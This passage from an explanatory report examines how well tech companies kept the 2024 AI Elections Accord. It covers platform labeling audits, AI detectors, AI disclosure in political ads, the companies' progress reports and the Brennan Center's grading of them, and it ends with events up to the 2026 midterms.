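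Meta did not publish the underlying totals. Less than 1% of 20,000 ratings would be fewer than 200 items, some of which could still have reached large audiences.

The figure does support a narrower claim, that fact-checkers working with Meta spent little of their effort on political AI fakes. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, wrote that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in that year's US election, and that bad actors still relied largely on older methods, such as staged images or real ones presented misleadingly. PolitiFact's assessment makes Clegg's broad conclusion more plausible, although the 1% figure can't establish it.

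### Uploading files and counting the labels

In 2025 and 2026, journalists tested the labels by uploading files they knew to be AI-made. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted one Sora video to eight social platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, and users had to open the description to see the note. The note called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the video's Content Credentials.

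A single video can't show how often a platform labels AI content. The companies' promises also differed, since TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta's promise covered images. Still, the Post used an unedited file with valid credentials from a signatory's tool, which the platforms should have been able to identify easily.

Indicator ran a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest, which did not sign the accord, had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos from its own tool.

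The results had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on a second audit. The tester made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and uploaded them to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that did not improve.

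Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), published by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, describes which platforms recognized which files. OpenAI and Google labeled AI content in Content Credentials, while Meta used a simpler metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the IPTC field, so it recognized all the files from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex Content Credentials. Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC field, even though its owner, Meta, sits on the steering committee of the C2PA, which sets the standard for Content Credentials.

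An OpenAI image with its credentials intact could therefore receive a label on LinkedIn but not on Instagram. IPTC recommended that generators write both kinds of metadata, a small change that would not require a new way of detecting AI.

Tests with fresh files are probably easier for the platforms than real deception, because the tester is not trying to hide anything. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits online platforms, instead looked at posts that already appeared in search results in 2025. On TikTok, about half of the posts with AI imagery had labels. On Instagram, 23% did, but the group found only 13 such posts, so only about three had labels. TikTok users' own disclosures were also often buried in long lists of hashtags.

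The companies have replied that labels are one safeguard among several and that the work is unfinished. A Google spokesperson, Christa Muldoon, told the Post that Content Credentials were part of the company's strategy and that "adoption will take time". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results and described labeling as a work in progress. In emails to the Brennan Center, Amazon's Schrantz (2025) described hidden watermarks in its newer image and video models, and Google's Michael Appel called tools such as SynthID "still nascent and case-specific".

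The accord acknowledged that no technical measure could remove the risk completely, so catching every fake is not a fair test of labels. This is a good defense when a determined forger has stripped out the metadata. It is a weaker defense when a platform fails to label an ordinary upload whose signal is intact, especially if the same company runs both the generator and the platform.

### Public detectors since 2024

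Since 2024, companies have also given the public more ways to check files. OpenAI now adds Google's SynthID watermark as well as Content Credentials to its images, and offers a public page for checking still images and audio. Meta released a detector for its own watermark in the summer of 2026. A July Reuters analysis, described by EBU Spotlight, found that the tool failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

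On 2 August 2026, new rules took effect in California and the European Union that require makers of generative AI to offer detection tools. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's tool correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

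Detectors can help when people use them. After the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image in June 2026 that seemed to show a female version of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico, Gemini detected that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. But most people who scroll past a picture won't upload it to a detector, and a negative result from one company's tool doesn't rule out that another company's AI made the image.

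### Disclosure in political ads

Platforms have more control over advertising because advertisers must go through them to run an ad. Meta said in 2024 that it would reject an ad if it found that a required AI disclosure was missing, and that it might penalize advertisers who repeatedly failed to disclose. When an advertiser disclosed AI use, Meta added a notice to the ad and kept the ad in a public library for seven years. The progress update did not report how many advertisers disclosed AI use or how many ads Meta rejected.

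By 2026, AI had become common in US campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI through 11 October. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Spending on the 220 videos exceeded $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 that the group had found for AI ads in the 2024 campaigns. One ad for the Texas Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave.

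The 70% does not measure how often campaigns broke platform rules. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and the platforms' 2024 rules mainly covered realistic content that could mislead. The group's count also includes broadcast and streaming television, where Google's and Meta's policies generally do not apply.

The researchers' search method may also have made disclosure look more common than it was. They followed news reports, watched for signs of AI in their own tracking and searched for ads with AI disclaimers, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier release from September. Ads that disclosed their use of AI were therefore easier to find. The group described its list as an undercount.

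No federal law requires such disclaimers, but more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws have not guaranteed disclosure. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) described an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, with AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The ad named Blakeman's campaign as its sponsor but did not mention AI, although a New York law requires disclosure. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

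Meta has since stopped relying only on advertisers' declarations. Since 1 June 2026, it has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and automatically labeled AI-made images and video, according to *Seven platforms, one rule*, an article on the technology trade site Compare the Cloud. Advertisers cannot opt out, but Meta can label AI content, including content made with other companies' tools, only if the scan recognizes it.

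## What the progress reports said and how they were graded

The accord did not require signatories to report on this work, but they had three chances to do so between May 2024 and January 2025. Two came when outsiders wrote to the companies with questions, and the third came through the accord's own website.

Senator Mark Warner, chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote first, sending 26 companies a letter on 14 May 2024 with nine questions to answer by 24 May. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), from Warner's office, reprints the letter. Warner asked, among other things, how companies attached provenance data to AI-made media, how many people had engaged with their education campaigns, and whether platforms would join a common database of content that broke their rules. His office said the letter went to every signatory, but the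 list of recipients leaves out ZEFR.

Warner released the replies on 7 August in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). The trade publication MeriTalk counted 19 at the time, and his office's page now lists 20, including ElevenLabs. Microsoft's reply also covered its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota did not reply. Makanju (2024) replied for OpenAI on 29 May.

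The senator credited many companies with clear policies and with testing their products before release. But he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement" and little sign of sustained work with local media and election officials. With under 100 days left before the US election, he was "deeply concerned" that the companies had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful fakes. The accord had asked them only to explore ways to share such information.

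The progress update followed in September. In December, after the US election, the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for further information, and 12 responded. Some of its emails also asked about the AI commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023, and parts of the replies were about those. Google wrote that the Brennan Center already had its latest update on the elections accord, then went through the White House list point by point. Amazon's Schrantz described security, testing and watermarks without mentioning elections. Meta, Anthropic and X did not reply.

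### Fourteen entries in the update

Fourteen of the 27 signatories (52%) contributed to the September update. The Brennan Center later wrote that less than half had contributed, but its own grading table also shows 14. Counting LinkedIn and GitHub as part of Microsoft would give 12 of 25, which is less than half, but the table grades them separately.

The entries on the AI Elections Accord's page have no common format. Google divided its entry under two headings, one for commitments 1 to 4 and another for 5 to 7. The eighth commitment, on public awareness, has no heading, and the entry mentions media literacy only in passing. Even in this relatively orderly entry, a reader can't match each measure to a single commitment.

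The entry from Nota, which sells AI tools to news organizations, is three sentences long. It mainly reports that dozens of TV stations, newspapers, radio stations and magazines had signed up for the company's system. Those sign-ups are more a measure of sales than a safeguard. X, Amazon, Snap and Stability AI have no entries.

Some entries described work that could have done little for voters in 2024, such as LG AI Research's AI assistant for LG employees and an ethics curriculum due by 2026. Others were more relevant. In August, McAfee released a detector that warned users when a video contained AI-made audio, but it ran only on certain new computers. Truepic helped Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, verify the identities of more than 8,000 candidates. It also gave the Carter Center's election monitors in Venezuela a way to record images with Content Credentials.

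None of the 14 entries gives the number of deceptive election fakes that a company found or removed. TikTok referred readers to a separate page about its removals.

### Training, campaigns and influence operations

Microsoft provided more figures than most companies. By September it had held more than 150 training sessions that year for "political stakeholders" in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants. It had also run a public campaign called "Check, Recheck, Vote" about AI risks and reliable sources of election information. Its campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million engagements. The American campaign, which had just begun, had reached six million people and produced 30,000 engagements.

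These numbers show that Microsoft did a substantial amount of work, but they don't measure whether it made anyone harder to fool. Fewer than one in 100 of the people reached abroad engaged with the campaigns, as did about one in 200 in the United States. The entry doesn't define engagement, which could be anything from watching a video to tapping a "like" button. The 350 million figure is also uncertain, because the Brennan Center's table calls it "impressions", which can count the same person many times. To measure an effect, Microsoft would have needed to compare people who saw the campaign with similar people who didn't, for example by asking both groups to pick out fakes, but it reported no such comparison.

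Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a $2 million "societal resilience fund" in May 2024. The money supported AI education through a program for older adults run by the American organization AARP, and through the Partnership on AI, the C2PA and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Each donor helped found the C2PA or sits on its steering committee, so part of the money went to a standard they were already promoting. The update doesn't report how many people the fund trained or what they learned.

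TikTok told the Brennan Center that, of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules, it had found over 97% before anyone reported them. The company took this as a sign that its investment in detection and labeling had "paid off". But the figure covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't show what share of all rule-breaking videos the company caught. The rules also cover more than AI content.

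OpenAI and Meta reported work against covert influence operations. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted "several" operations, shared what it learned with governments, civil society and other companies, and published its findings. Meta wrote that it continued to find and disrupt people trying to interfere in politics, and that it analyzed their use of generative AI in its public reports. Neither entry includes a count of operations or accounts, or an estimate of how many people saw the material.

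Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, drew a hopeful conclusion from the large AI developers' reports, which indicated that bad actors had "marginal to no success" in using AI to shape the US elections. The reports are useful evidence about the operations the companies caught, but weaker evidence about the overall threat, since a company can't report an operation it failed to notice, and an operation banned from one company's tools may move to another's. Frazier also acknowledged that many deepfakes spread online that year, including videos made by Russians.

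### How the Brennan Center graded the reports

In February 2025 the Brennan Center published grades for all 27 signatories. It used each company's reply to Warner, its entry in the update and its reply to the December request, and for each document it rated the eight commitments as met, partly met or not met. A company's combined grade for a commitment was its best rating across the three documents.

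The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains its grading standards. To be graded "met", a company had to describe specific actions that covered most of the examples in the accord. The graders were stricter where the accord used firm wording and more lenient where it used phrases such as "might include". They excused a company from commitments that did not fit its business, so the chip designer Arm didn't need a policy on deepfakes.

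On public awareness, for example, Google wrote in its September update that it supported "media literacy efforts", which earned a "partly met". It had earlier told Warner about election information panels, €25 million for media literacy programs and support for a fact-checking fund, and that account earned a "met". Google's combined grade was therefore "met".

On average, the companies that reported addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments, or a little over five. Addressing a commitment is a lower bar than meeting it, since a vague sentence was enough. These are the combined grades for six of the best-known signatories, with the number of occasions on which each one reported:

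| Company | Reports, out of three | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Microsoft received one "not met", for assessing its models' risks, and Anthropic received one for public awareness. X received only one "met", for addressing deceptive content, because it had described its rules on manipulated media to Warner.

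Companies that reported more often generally did better, as expected when only the best rating counts. LG AI Research, however, answered all three times and never received a "met".

### Problems with the grades

The graders accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside information. X's grades, for example, could not reflect the loosely restricted image generator it released in August 2024, because X did not mention it. The grades therefore measure how fully a company described its work, and a company could score worse than one that did less but wrote more about it.

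The "not met" rating is the most misleading. A company received it for a commitment if it never reported or if its report left that commitment out. Missing reports account for 65.5% of these ratings across the three occasions, and omissions for the other 34.5%. Neither is evidence that a company did nothing. The Brennan Center's appendix accurately labels the rating "Commitment not met or no information provided", but the table shortens this to "Commitment not met". Someone who reads only the table could conclude that NetApp, which never reported, had broken all eight commitments.

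Using the best rating reduces this problem for companies that skipped one report and sent a good one later, but it doesn't help with commitments that nobody asked about. None of Warner's nine questions concerned assessing models for election risks, the accord's second commitment. Google and Anthropic volunteered the information. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not, and each received a "not met" for that part of its reply, even if it had answered every question. The companies were answering a specific list of questions, although the Brennan Center described the format of the replies as "open-ended".

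OpenAI's perfect score also depends on its last report, a reply to the Brennan Center after the US election. Neither of its 2024 reports had earned a "met" for assessing its models or for detecting deceptive content, but the reply earned both. According to the table's summary, OpenAI supported its claim to have assessed its models by citing its network of outside testers, its published evaluations and similar work, none of it specific to elections. That grade looks generous by the standard applied to Meta, which reported "extensive" testing of its models in September but received only a "partly met" because it gave no examples of testing for deceptive election content.

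Google's score is more solid in this respect, because its reply to Warner earned all eight "met" ratings by itself. But the graders were inconsistent about one of its later reports, an email that added nothing on public awareness and only pointed to the September update. They rated the email "met" on that commitment, although they had rated the update "partly met". The difference didn't change Google's combined grade.

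The small gaps between companies in the table therefore mean little. The difference between Google and X is more informative because X had the same opportunities to report and used only one. X told the public much less about its work than Google did, though it did not necessarily do less.

### Audits and voluntary reports

The Brennan Center blamed much of this uncertainty on the accord's lack of common measures and outside checks. It recommended that any future accord specify in more detail what companies must report, and that nonprofits help draft the terms. It also wanted signatories to pay into a shared fund for independent audits, with academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors.

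Common measures would fix the simpler problems. If every company with an image generator had to report requests received, requests refused and the results of a standard test, readers could compare companies without relying on how well each report was written. Audits would be harder to arrange, because auditors would need internal records such as logs of refused requests, and the proposal does not specify what access they would have.

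There is also a reasonable case for voluntary reporting, because without the companies' replies the public would know much less about what they did. The Brennan Center itself called the more substantial replies "important voluntary accountability" at a time when many governments required none. Frazier praised OpenAI for publishing reports on misuse during the election, and Anthropic for explaining what it had learned from Clio, a tool that groups users' conversations by topic.

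Frazier, however, wanted lawmakers to extend these measures and make them compulsory, because a company's next leaders might drop voluntary ones. He pointed to CrowdTangle, a tool Meta had given researchers and then shut down.

### The accord after 2024

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and the signatories do not appear to have renewed them. The September update seems to be their only joint report. It stops about two months before the US election, so it leaves out the figures that OpenAI and Meta published afterwards on refused image requests.

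To continue the discussion, the Munich Security Conference brought signatories together with senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. In February 2025 it helped hold a roundtable in Munich with 25 representatives of technology companies, government, universities and civil society. The conference's page on the accord mentions no new commitments from either event.

Before the 2026 US midterms, pressure again came mostly from outside the companies. In March, Warner sent 17 companies a list of recommended measures, which he released in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). The recipients included nine of the accord's signatories and non-signatories such as Midjourney, Reddit and Pinterest. He called the accord and similar voluntary efforts imperfect but "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before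 the vote. Unlike his 2024 letter, this one had no questions or deadline, and he only invited the companies to commit publicly to the measures.

In May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would keep misleading election information from voters, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI announced its midterm plans that month, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* described them as building on the 2024 commitments. Those plans covered only OpenAI, and in June Bernard likewise had to compare separate policies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than a shared set of promises.

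Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter from 24 civil society groups published the same month, is the clearest sign that the accord had lapsed. The groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections, which would make little sense if the signatories had already renewed it. They also wanted reports before and after the November vote with figures on the election problems each company found, how it found them, what it did about them, and how many users asked about voting.

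On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, Democratic lawmakers who oversee intelligence and elections were still asking for stronger safeguards against deceptive AI content, false voting information and foreign influence campaigns. They accused the companies of "backsliding", according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).
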